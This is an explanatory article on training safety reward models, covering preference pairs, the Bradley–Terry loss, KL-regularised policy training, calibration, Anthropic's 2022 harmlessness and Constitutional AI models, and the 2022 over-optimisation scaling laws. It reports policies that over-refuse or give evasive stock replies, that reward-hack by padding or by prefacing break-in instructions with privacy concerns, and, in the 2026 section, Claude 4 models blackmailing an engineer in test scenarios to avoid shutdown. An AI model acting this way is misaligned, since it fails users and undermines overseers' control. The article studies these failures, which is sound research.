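# Reward models for AI safety training: preference data, failure modes and stability

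## How a safety reward model is trained and used

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the response's score. Developers of AI chatbots use these scores to train a second network, the language model that answers users, to produce high-scoring responses more often. In reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, this second network is called the "policy". The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It suits goals such as harmlessness, which people can recognise more easily than they can define. Nobody has a formula that separates every dangerous answer from every acceptable one, but most people can look at two answers and identify the worse one.

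*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, divides it into three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect preference data and fit a reward model to them, and then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. OpenAI used these steps to train InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022). The same steps produce a safety reward model when the preference data record judgements about harm.

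### From a label to a score

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get into a former partner's email account without her noticing, and the chatbot produces two responses. In response A, it explains how to work out the answers to her security questions. In response B, it declines, points out that this would be a crime, and offers to help separate the accounts the couple shared. A labeller told to pick the less harmful response marks B as chosen and A as rejected. The prompt, the two responses and the label make up one preference pair.

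Labellers often rank more than two responses to a prompt. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank four to nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Safety data also need adversarial prompts, which are written to draw out harmful content. Ordinary users seldom supply these, so for the safety reward model in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), expert annotators marked safety violations in responses to a curated set. The project used a separate reward model for helpfulness.

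The reward model itself usually begins as a copy of a language model. Developers remove the layer that predicts the next word and put in its place a small layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of the response into one number. They then fit the network to the pairs under the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how scores relate to choices. For a prompt $x$ and a score function $r$, it puts the probability that a labeller prefers B to A at

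$$P(B \succ A \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,B) - r(x,A)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The difference between the two scores is the margin. If B scores 1.5 and A scores 0.5, the margin is 1. σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeller will prefer B 73% of the time. A margin of 0 gives 50%, and a margin of 3 gives 95%.

Training minimises the average of the following loss over all pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one:

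$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss is 0.31 when the network correctly scores B above A by 1. If it scored A above B by 1 instead, the loss would be 1.31, and the correction to the network's weights would be almost three times as large. Pairs that the network already orders correctly by a wide margin barely change the weights. Lambert notes that developers commonly go through the data only once because further passes lead to overfitting.

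### Why no score means "safe enough"

Now add 10 to every score. B gets 11.5 and A gets 10.5, the margin is still 1, and the loss is still 0.31. The constant $c$ cancels whatever its size:

$$\big(r(x,B)+c\big) - \big(r(x,A)+c\big) = r(x,B) - r(x,A).$$

The constant added to the rewards can even differ between prompts, because the loss only compares responses to the same prompt. Zhao (2026) proves this in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning. No number of preference pairs can therefore determine where zero lies on the reward scale. OpenAI set the zero by convention for InstructGPT, shifting the reward model so that the responses its labellers had written averaged 0.

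This gap matters for safety. If both responses to the email question had given working instructions, the labeller would still have had to choose one, and training would have pushed up the score of the milder set. A developer who wants to block every response below some threshold cannot get that threshold from such a model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes the same point about "safety gating", saying that a Bradley–Terry score needs an extra calibration layer before anyone can treat it as a probability.

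Labelling individual responses as safe or unsafe can fix the zero point of the scores. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model whose helpfulness reward model was trained on 66,000 pairs. Its safety reward model was trained on 106,000 prompts whose responses had such labels. The usual loss for these labels is −log σ(r) for a safe response and −log(1 − σ(r)) for an unsafe one. Adding 10 to every score now increases the loss, because every unsafe response would be rated almost certainly safe. A cost model is trained on both preference pairs and safety labels, and its zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe.

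### Training the policy

With the reward model in hand, developers look for a policy π that maximises expected reward minus β times KL divergence:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model π_ref, normally the model at the start of this stage, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

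The objective has an exact solution, in which the policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. In a simplified version of the email example, A and B are the only possible responses, the starting model gives A 80% of the time, and B has a margin of 1. With β = 1, the odds of B against A grow by a factor of 2.7, which raises B to about 40%, so the policy still helps with the break-in six times out of ten. With β = 0.2, the odds grow by a factor of 148, which raises B to 97%, and the policy helps with the break-in about once in forty times. However, a low β also multiplies the reward model's mistakes by the same factor.

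Real responses are far too numerous for anyone to compute this solution directly. Four methods are in common use.

**Best-of-n sampling** draws n responses to a prompt from the policy, scores them with a reward model, and gives the user the highest-scoring one. It doesn't change the policy's weights, but it requires running the separate reward model for every answer.

**PPO** (proximal policy optimisation) changes the policy's weights. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the score. If the result is higher than expected, PPO makes the response more likely, with a limit on how far each update can go. The expected result comes from another network, the value model, which PPO needs in addition to the reward model.

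**GRPO**, group relative policy optimisation, which Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, does not use a value model. The policy generates a group of responses to one prompt (sixteen, in the first stage of DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning), and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The rewards must come from a separate source, which can be a reward model, a fixed rule or a language model acting as judge. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) uses Qwen3-32B as a judge with a five-point scale.

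**DPO**, direct preference optimisation, needs no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the exact solution around, so that a response's score becomes β times the logarithm of how much more likely the policy makes it than the reference model does. They put that into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the policy on the preference pairs directly:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

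The reward model has no score that marks a response as "safe enough", which affects both best-of-n sampling and GRPO. If all n responses are bad, best-of-n returns the least bad one. Similarly, if GRPO samples sixteen sets of break-in instructions with slightly different scores, it reinforces the mildest of them. When all sixteen scores are identical, the prompt provides no training signal.

### What is particular to safety

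Serious harm is rare in ordinary traffic. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers flag outputs that contained violent or sexual content, gave harmful advice or denigrated a protected class, but most of these flags were too rare for statistically significant comparisons between models. They had earlier tried a general label, "potentially harmful", but dropped it because labellers had to speculate too much about how people would use the outputs. Adversarial prompts solve the rarity problem, but training then uses a mix of requests quite unlike what the finished system will receive.

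Such a mix also strongly rewards refusal. A third possible answer to the email question, "I can't help with that," does no harm, and if every prompt in the training set is dangerous, a policy that gives this answer to everything will score close to the maximum. The result is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Someone locked out of their own email account, for example, gets the same answer as someone trying to break into another person's. Developers can only detect this by testing for it. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a study of safety training for reasoning models, reports the share of harmful responses on three benchmarks and the refusal rate on XSTest's benign prompts, which are harmless questions that sound dangerous. It also averages the four rates, which can hide over-refusal. A model that refused everything would score 0, 0, 0 and 100, an average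 of 25, the same as a model that answered harmfully 30% of the time on each benchmark and wrongly refused 10% of the time. The judge in *Safety Mid-Training* addresses the cause of over-refusal by scoring responses to safety prompts for helpfulness as well as safety.

Labellers also disagree about which response is better. InstructGPT's labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, and reward models trained on their choices predicted them with 72.4% accuracy, or 69.6% for labellers whose choices had been left out of the training data. Those figures cover preferences of every kind. When labellers disagree about harm, the minority may be better informed. For example, someone who has been stalked may notice a danger in a response that four other labellers find harmless. Zhao warns that a majority label can hide serious harm to a minority for this reason. Collecting more pairs does not necessarily help.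 Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference learning, cite a result that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal which types of annotator made them, and that identifying those types requires rankings of three or more responses.

Maximising average reward can favour a policy that occasionally produces a catastrophic response. If one policy scores 2 on 999 responses and −50 on a single catastrophic one, and another scores 1.9 on all 1,000, the first has the higher mean, 1.948, so the objective favours it. The catastrophic response may not even score as low as −50, because nothing in the Bradley–Terry loss requires it to. The margin between two scores reflects how reliably labellers prefer one response to the other. Nearly everyone prefers a polite reply to a rude one and a refusal to a recipe for poison, so the two margins can be equal despite the difference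 in harm.

### Calibration

A reward model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often labellers agree with it. When it gives a response a 73% chance of being preferred, labellers should prefer that response about 73% of the time. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error. It is computed by grouping predictions with similar probabilities, finding the absolute difference between average predicted probability and accuracy in each group, and averaging these differences weighted by group size.

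For example, a reward model might be tested on 100 preference pairs kept out of training. In 60 of them, it gives its favoured response a 90% chance of being the preferred one and is right in 48 (80%), a gap of 0.10. In the other 40, it gives a 60% chance and is right in 26 (65%), a gap of 0.05. The expected calibration error is the average gap weighted by the share of pairs, which is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

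A reward model's calibration can change while its accuracy stays the same. Doubling every score changes neither the order of any pair nor the accuracy, but it turns a predicted probability of 73% into 88%. Expected calibration error is also an average, so a few serious errors may barely change it. If ten pairs in a thousand concern grave harm and the model gets all ten wrong at 95% confidence, they add less than 0.01 to the total.

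### Where the error sits

Labelling errors can make a safety reward wrong. If a tired labeller picks the wrong response in a pair, a reward model that fits the data perfectly will reproduce the mistake. The remedy is to have people label the pair again, but when the labels concern harm, it is often unclear whether the second label corrects a mistake or records another opinion.

The fitted model can also be wrong when the labels are right. For example, if longer responses usually won in the training data, the network may score A above B because A is longer. Testing the model on held-out pairs with reliable labels will expose this error.

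Errors that appear only during optimisation are harder to catch. Suppose the reward model orders A and B correctly, along with every other held-out pair. During training, the policy produces a new type of response that opens with a paragraph of concern about privacy law and then explains the security questions anyway. In the preference data, paragraphs of concern nearly always appeared in safe responses, so the new response outscores B, and the policy learns to write more like it. Labellers had never judged a similar response because no model had written one. Zhao describes this as a generalisation gap between the responses that produced the training data and those that the optimised policy produces. Held-out accuracy cannot detect this gap, so someone has to judge new responses from the trained policy.

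Reward hacking occurs when the policy earns a high score by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing what its developers wanted. Zhao's examples include padding, confident falsehoods and superficial patterns of refusal. Over-optimisation is the same problem treated as a matter of degree. The learned score is a proxy for some true standard, called the gold reward, and over-optimisation is training past the point where a higher proxy reward brings a lower gold reward. A 2022 experiment traced this curve in detail.

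In the second stage of reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps because they had found that longer use may lead to reward hacking. DPO does not avoid the problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. As Raheja and Pochhi point out, it still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, and its preference pairs are still a finite sample of people's judgments.

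## Anthropic's harmlessness models of 2022, from human labels to AI labels

Anthropic published two methods of building a harmlessness reward in 2022. In April, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) fitted reward models to the choices of paid online workers. The data became a public dataset called HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless"), whose labels other researchers later audited. In December, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) kept the workers' judgements about helpfulness but took the judgements about harm from a language model. Anthropic has since changed much of its training.

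### How the workers labelled harm

A worker typed a message, the model returned two responses, and the worker picked one. The conversation continued from the chosen response, and a typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. Bai and colleagues ran two versions of this task. In the helpfulness version, workers asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the red-teaming version, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as toxic language or help with planning a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful response. For the red-teaming comparisons, the reward model was trained to give the less harmful response the higher score.

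Red-teaming conversations therefore became steadily more harmful. Given the two answers about a former partner's email account, a red-teaming worker would have picked the break-in instructions and continued from there. This format suited Anthropic's aim of having workers explore how badly its models could behave, but it turned out to be a poor way to teach good behaviour.

The researchers let workers use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The interface recorded how strongly a worker preferred one response, but the researchers used this only to discard the weakest preferences, and they weighted the rest equally.

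Most of the labels came from Amazon's online task marketplace, Mechanical Turk, and the rest from the freelancing site Upwork. Roughly 20 of the most prolific Mechanical Turk workers produced about 80% of the data. Anthropic's researchers judged these prolific workers by the sophistication and variety of their conversations, assuming that people who wrote well would also choose well between responses, and kept working with the best. They never filtered workers by whether their labels agreed with anyone else's. In a later check of about 320 comparisons, the researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They called this poor compared with projects such as InstructGPT, though they suspected that the sample was unusually hard.

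The comparisons came in three batches, which differ in the models that wrote the responses.

| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Initial model with best-of-n sampling | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Policies trained by reinforcement learning | 22,000 | 0 |

The initial model had 52 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and had learned to behave as if every conversation began with a prompt asking for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. For the next batch, a reward model fitted to the first batch picked the best of several responses, usually 16. For the last batch, the team repeated a cycle roughly weekly for about five weeks. Each time, the team trained the best policy it could, used it to collect new comparisons from the workers, added these to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies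 from scratch.

The weekly cycle was meant to give the reward model examples of the high-scoring responses that a trained policy produces. In a controlled test, the team trained one policy with comparisons from the first batch and another with an equal number drawn evenly from all three. Workers clearly preferred the second policy. However, the test covered only helpfulness. The weekly cycle added no red-teaming comparisons, so the reward model had learned about harm almost entirely from the initial model's responses.

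### Accuracy and calibration

Anthropic's papers call their reward models "preference models". Bai and colleagues trained them in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. For models trained only on helpfulness data, the share of held-out comparisons that they ordered correctly roughly followed

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.015 \log d + 0.007 \log s,$$

where d is the number of comparisons divided by 80,000 and s is the number of parameters divided by 100 billion. A model with 100 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons would reach 72%. Doubling the data helped about twice as much as doubling the size of the network. The trend was less regular when the training data also included red-teaming comparisons.

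The reward model's accuracy fell as the responses improved. The last reward model, trained on data from all three batches, was right on 74% of held-out comparisons from the first batch, 70% from the second and 67% from the third. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because two good responses are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one. The drop also means that the reward model is least reliable on the kind of response that further training produces.

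The team also tested a reward model on comparisons that Anthropic's researchers had written to cover helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It scored 86%, while another group had reported an average human score of 75%. In its three most confident mistakes, it rated a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. One of these answers, about American presidential elections, gave the wrong number of electors.

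The reward models were well calibrated on held-out comparisons. When a reward model trained only on helpfulness data scored one response 1 point higher than the other, workers preferred that response close to 73% of the time, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident, as workers agreed with them a little more often than predicted.

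If a reward model is well calibrated, developers can use its scores to predict how often people will prefer one model to another. When a policy's average score rises by 1 during training, people should prefer it to the starting model about 73% of the time. But when workers compared versions of the final policy from different points in training, they preferred the later versions by less than the reward model had predicted. Bai and colleagues traced much of the gap to a difference in the conversations. During training, the policy added one response to conversations that other models had started, while in the workers' tests the models being compared wrote every response. Adding score differences together may also overstate people's preferences. If response A beats B by 2 and B beats C by 2, the scores imply that A beats C by 4, but people's actual preference for A over C is probably weaker.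 The rest of the gap came from the policy exploiting errors in the reward model.

### Scoring a policy with a second reward model

Asking workers to compare versions of a policy is slow and expensive, so Bai and colleagues also tried a cheaper check. They split the comparisons from the first two batches in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They trained a policy against one reward model and used the other only to score the results. The policy could exploit quirks in the first half of the data but had no opportunity to learn those in the second.

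The two reward models' scores stayed close for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training scored the policy higher than the other did, a sign of over-optimisation. Larger reward models were more robust to this than smaller ones. The policies in these experiments could write at most 32 tokens per response, about two dozen words, so the scores may diverge at a different point for longer responses.

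The check also misses any error that both reward models share. Both halves of the data came from the same workers and the same language models. If safe responses in both halves came with paragraphs of concern about privacy, both reward models would overrate break-in instructions that open with such a paragraph. The two scores would rise together while the policy got worse. The researchers called the experiments inconclusive for this reason. A narrow gap between the scores is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong, though a widening gap is good evidence of a problem.

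### Reward and the square root of KL divergence

In all these training runs, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the model it started as. For example, a policy that had gained 1 point of reward at a KL divergence of 4 would have gained about 2 points in total at a divergence of 16.

Bai and colleagues explained this by considering a small change to the policy, of size δ. KL divergence is zero when the policy hasn't changed and can never be negative, so the starting point is a minimum. Near a minimum, a smooth curve grows with the square of the distance:

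$$\mathrm{KL} \approx a\,\delta^2.$$

The reward has no reason to be at a maximum or minimum there, because nobody had yet optimised the starting model for it. It therefore grows in proportion to the change itself:

$$\text{reward gain} \approx b\,\delta \approx \frac{b}{\sqrt{a}}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

The approximation holds only for small changes, and the researchers inferred from the good fit that most of the training stayed within that range. They speculated that developers could treat a departure from the line as a warning of new behaviour. However, the line describes only the reward model's own score. In another 2022 experiment, researchers fitted laws to both the learned score and the gold reward.

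The KL penalty did little to constrain these policies. Its weight, β, was 0.001, and the KL divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty seldom reduced the reward by more than 0.1. The researchers thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

### Why harmlessness training produced evasive answers

Helpfulness and harmlessness often call for opposite choices. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons will tend to prefer working instructions for breaking into an email account, because they do what the user asked. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other.

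A single reward model could still learn both helpfulness and harmlessness from mixed data, especially if it was large. The team tested this by raising the weight on the loss for red-teaming comparisons from 1 to 10. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest model and 1.5% for the largest. The researchers suggested that large models were better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones and could then apply a different standard to each.

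The policies had more trouble with the mixture. Early in the project, many of them gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy if a user expressed any displeasure. When the team scored one policy separately on the two kinds of prompt, they found that it had over-optimised harmlessness while it was still learning to be helpful. Its responses to red-teaming prompts scored about as high as the best responses in the harmlessness data. Its scores on helpfulness prompts were within the ordinary range of the data and could still rise.

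The researchers' explanation was that refusing is easier to learn than helping. A policy only has to recognise harmful requests to refuse them, but to score well on helpfulness it has to write good answers to questions about anything from grammar to software.

The labels also gave the policy little incentive to do more than refuse. The researchers wanted what they called a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the user out of it. But workers always continued from the more harmful response, so after the first exchange the data contained little guidance on what a thoughtful reply would look like. The researchers planned to have workers choose the best response in future. In an early attempt at something similar, workers who were trying to provoke harm got confused and made mistakes when they had to pick the least harmful response. In the meantime,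 the team used a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, which reduced the reward for refusing everything but could not teach the policy how to refuse well.

In December, Bai and colleagues added that the workers had rewarded evasiveness because their instructions had concerned only harm. The resulting assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could give evasive replies for the rest of the conversation.

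### Replacing the workers' harm labels

Constitutional AI used no human labels of harm. Its "constitution" consisted of 16 short written principles for comparing responses and a separate set for rewriting them. Bai and colleagues admitted that they had chosen the principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research purposes.

The team first improved the responses that the reward model would later compare. A model trained only to be helpful answered a red-teaming prompt, criticised its answer against one of the rewriting principles, and wrote a revision. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The first answer recommends an app, and the revision advises against hacking because it would invade the neighbour's privacy. The model wrote four critiques and revisions for each of 182,831 prompts. People had written 42,496 of the prompts, and a language model had written the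 rest. The team then fine-tuned a fresh language model on the revisions and ordinary helpful answers. Because the revisions usually engaged with the request, the new model could produce the thoughtful refusals that the April data had lacked.

This new model wrote two responses to each red-teaming prompt. A separate language model, the feedback model, received the conversation, a randomly chosen principle and the two responses, labelled (A) and (B). One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". This input ended with "The answer is:", and the researchers recorded the probability that the feedback model gave to each option. They then rescaled the two probabilities to sum to one and used them as the label. For example, if the feedback model gave B a probability of 0.35 and A 0.15, the label would be a 70% preference for B.

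With a label of p for response B, and with m as the amount by which B's score exceeds A's, the Bradley–Terry loss becomes

$$L = -\,p \log \sigma(m) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-m).$$

If p is 1, the loss keeps falling as m grows, so training always pushes the two scores further apart. If p is 0.7, the loss is lowest at

$$m = \log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85,$$

which is the margin at which the reward model itself predicts a 70% preference for B. Any wider margin increases the loss. A graded label of this kind therefore tells the reward model how clear the case was.

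Graded labels worked much better than labels of 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues suspected this was because the feedback model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, as they had found on test questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They trained the final reward model on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. The April project had collected only about 44,000 human comparisons for harmlessness.

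### Why the labels were clamped to 40–60%

The researchers also asked the feedback model to reason step by step before choosing, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. This made larger models noticeably more accurate on a test of 438 comparisons. But the reasoning usually ended by naming the less harmful response, and the model then gave that response a probability close to 1, however difficult the comparison was.

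Labels like these push the reward model toward very large margins. The loss is lowest at a margin of 4.6 for a label of 0.99, and at 6.9 for a label of 0.999. Policies trained with such labels learned to give more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues therefore clamped the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, so that the loss was never lowest at a margin greater than log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. They had also tried limits of 20% and 80%, which allow margins up to 1.39 and improved the results slightly, but the tighter limits improved them further.

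Clamping throws away information. Nearly all the original probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so nearly all the clamped ones were 40% or 60%. The reward model could learn which response the feedback model preferred, but obvious and close cases got the same label. If the feedback model was right more than 60% of the time, the reward model would be under-confident. The team could have recovered graded labels by having the feedback model reason through each comparison several times and averaging the answers, but this would have taken much more computation.

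### Less evasion, and new stock phrases

The policies trained on AI labels were almost never evasive. Workers judged them significantly more harmless than policies trained on human harm labels, with little loss of helpfulness.

Part of this advantage arose because Bai and colleagues now told workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The human labels came from the earlier project, which lacked this rule, so the test penalised the older kind of policy for evasiveness that its training had rewarded. The researchers acknowledged this. They also trained a model to rate the harmfulness of whole conversations from 0 to 4, and ran it on responses to 64 red-teaming prompts. By that measure, the policies trained on human harm labels and those trained on AI labels both became less harmful during training. The evidence that AI labels produced better refusals is therefore stronger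 than the evidence that they prevented more harm.

With too much training, some of the new policies became overly harsh with users who made harmful requests. Others added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one policy firmly rejected the idea, then told the user that they were valued exactly as they were and offered to listen if they wanted to talk more.

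The April policies had recommended therapy for much the same reason. Policies trained with human labels and with AI labels learned different stock phrases, but both kinds of labels rewarded phrases that fit almost any sensitive prompt, so further training made the policies use them more often.

AI labels made accusatory and over-reactive responses easier to address. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage such responses. With human workers, the same change would have required new instructions and new data collection. The researchers also found that drawing each label's principle at random from all 16 gave a more robust reward model than using the same principle for every label. They described the resulting improvements in the policies' responses as qualitative.

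### Anthropic's safety rewards in 2026

Anthropic still uses a constitution to produce training data. In January 2026, it replaced its list of standalone principles with a long document that explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants, hoping that Claude will apply those reasons sensibly in new situations. Claude uses this document to generate several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses. Rankings can train a reward model, as the AI comparisons did in 2022, but Anthropic did not say in its announcement how many rankings there are or how they enter the reward.

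*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which one of Anthropic's more recent reward models performed badly. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of the data used to train these models to be helpful, honest and harmless came from ordinary chats, without the software tools available in the tests. The researchers generated similar scenarios and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that a language model had judged acceptable, which reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. Selecting responses by their scores from the reward model used for RLHF worked even less well. The researchers believe that this reward model "was not well calibrated" on what good behaviour looks like in such situations. The 2022 reward models had a similar limitation, since they were reliably calibrated only for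 responses like those in their data.

Anthropic has since widened the range of situations in its harmlessness training. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools and more varied instructions to existing training prompts, and behaviour on the test scenarios improved faster, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic aims to make all of Claude's training consistent with that document. Kutasov and colleagues list making rewards consistent with it among the unsolved problems.

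## The 2022 experiment that measured over-optimisation

Anthropic's researchers saw their policies pick up stock phrases as training went on, but they could not tell precisely when further training began to make responses worse. Finding that point requires judging a policy's responses repeatedly as its score rises, which is too expensive to do with human judges. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a second reward model instead of people. They found that true quality rises and then falls as a policy moves away from its starting point, and that two short formulas describe the curve.

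### A reward model in place of people

The three OpenAI researchers used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as their gold reward model, meaning they treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as chosen. They kept 10,000 of these comparisons for testing and fitted smaller reward models, called proxies, to the other 90,000. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Like any reward model fitted to human labels, each proxy was trained on a limited number of choices and had to generalise from them.

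The policies were language models of 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on responses that people had written for InstructGPT. The researchers optimised them against a proxy with best-of-n sampling or PPO, then scored the results with the gold model. They set the starting policy's average score to 0 and rescaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of ten responses, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model scored it 0.48. Of a hundred responses, the proxy's highest-scoring one was a sentence about tornadoes and sharp debris, which scored 0.90 on the proxy but −0.34 on the gold model. Results for any one prompt are erratic, and the regular pattern appears only in averages over many prompts.

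### The two curves

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved by the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy, which they called d. For best-of-n, the usual formula for the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

where log is the natural logarithm. Picking the best of 16 responses gives a KL divergence of 1.8, and picking the best of 60,000 gives only 10. The average gold reward R followed

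$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

with separate values of α and β for each method. α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation pulls it back down.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so

$$d^{*} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^{*} = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

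For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so

$$d^{*} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^{*} = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.4 in the reinforcement-learning formula. These values are only for illustration.

| d | KL divergence | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.7 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.8 (peak) |
| 9 | 81 | 1.1 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |

At d = 12.2, the policy is no better than it was at the start. The top of the curve is fairly flat, so stopping at a KL divergence of 9 instead of 20 would give up only about 6% of the peak gain. A developer who doesn't know where the peak is therefore loses little by stopping somewhat early.

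The proxy score keeps rising throughout. Gao and colleagues could not find a formula that fitted the curve well, but at larger distances the score grew roughly in proportion to d, much as Anthropic's reward did. Anthropic's researchers had speculated that a departure from this straight line could be a sign of new behaviour. In the example, the line could stay straight up to d = 9 while the policy lost 40% of its gains.

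The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after looking at values of n up to 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the results accurately. The reinforcement-learning formula is less reliable near the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

### Why the gold reward turns down

Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Suppose each proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold scores and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy will then, on average, score 1 point above average on the gold model, and the other point will be noise. Choosing a response with a higher proxy score therefore still raises the expected gold score, though by only half as much.

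The gold score can fall only if the proxy's errors grow as the policy moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues attributed this growth mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after it stops helping, and the policy's answers keep getting longer. The researchers had seen this problem in other experiments with InstructGPT's prompts. They associated the coefficient α with the steady loss caused by random error, and β with most of the later fall.

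### What moves the peak

Larger proxies were harder to over-optimise. With reinforcement learning, the researchers could use the same α for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Small changes in β have a large effect on the peak because β appears in an exponent. If β fell from 0.4 to 0.3 in the example, the peak gold reward would rise from 1.8 to 3.1, and the policy would reach it at a KL divergence of 106 instead of 20.

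More preference data also helped, but the results did not fit a formula as cleanly as those for proxy size did. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, whereas training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

The size of the policy mattered less than the researchers had expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with better responses and gained less from optimisation than the smaller one. Both reached their highest gold score at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The experiment compared only two sizes, so it is weak evidence about policies hundreds of times larger.

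At a given distance from the starting policy, the KL penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged, which widened the gap between them. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller distance, so it acted much like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warned that these results might depend on their training settings, but they are consistent with Anthropic researchers' suspicion that their own penalty was unnecessary.

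KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning required a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and over-optimisation began at a larger divergence. A KL limit that works for one method may therefore be much too loose or too strict for another.

Collecting fresh labels during training should push the peak further out. If a developer divides a distance d into k equal rounds and fits a new proxy before each, and if α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the formula becomes

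$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

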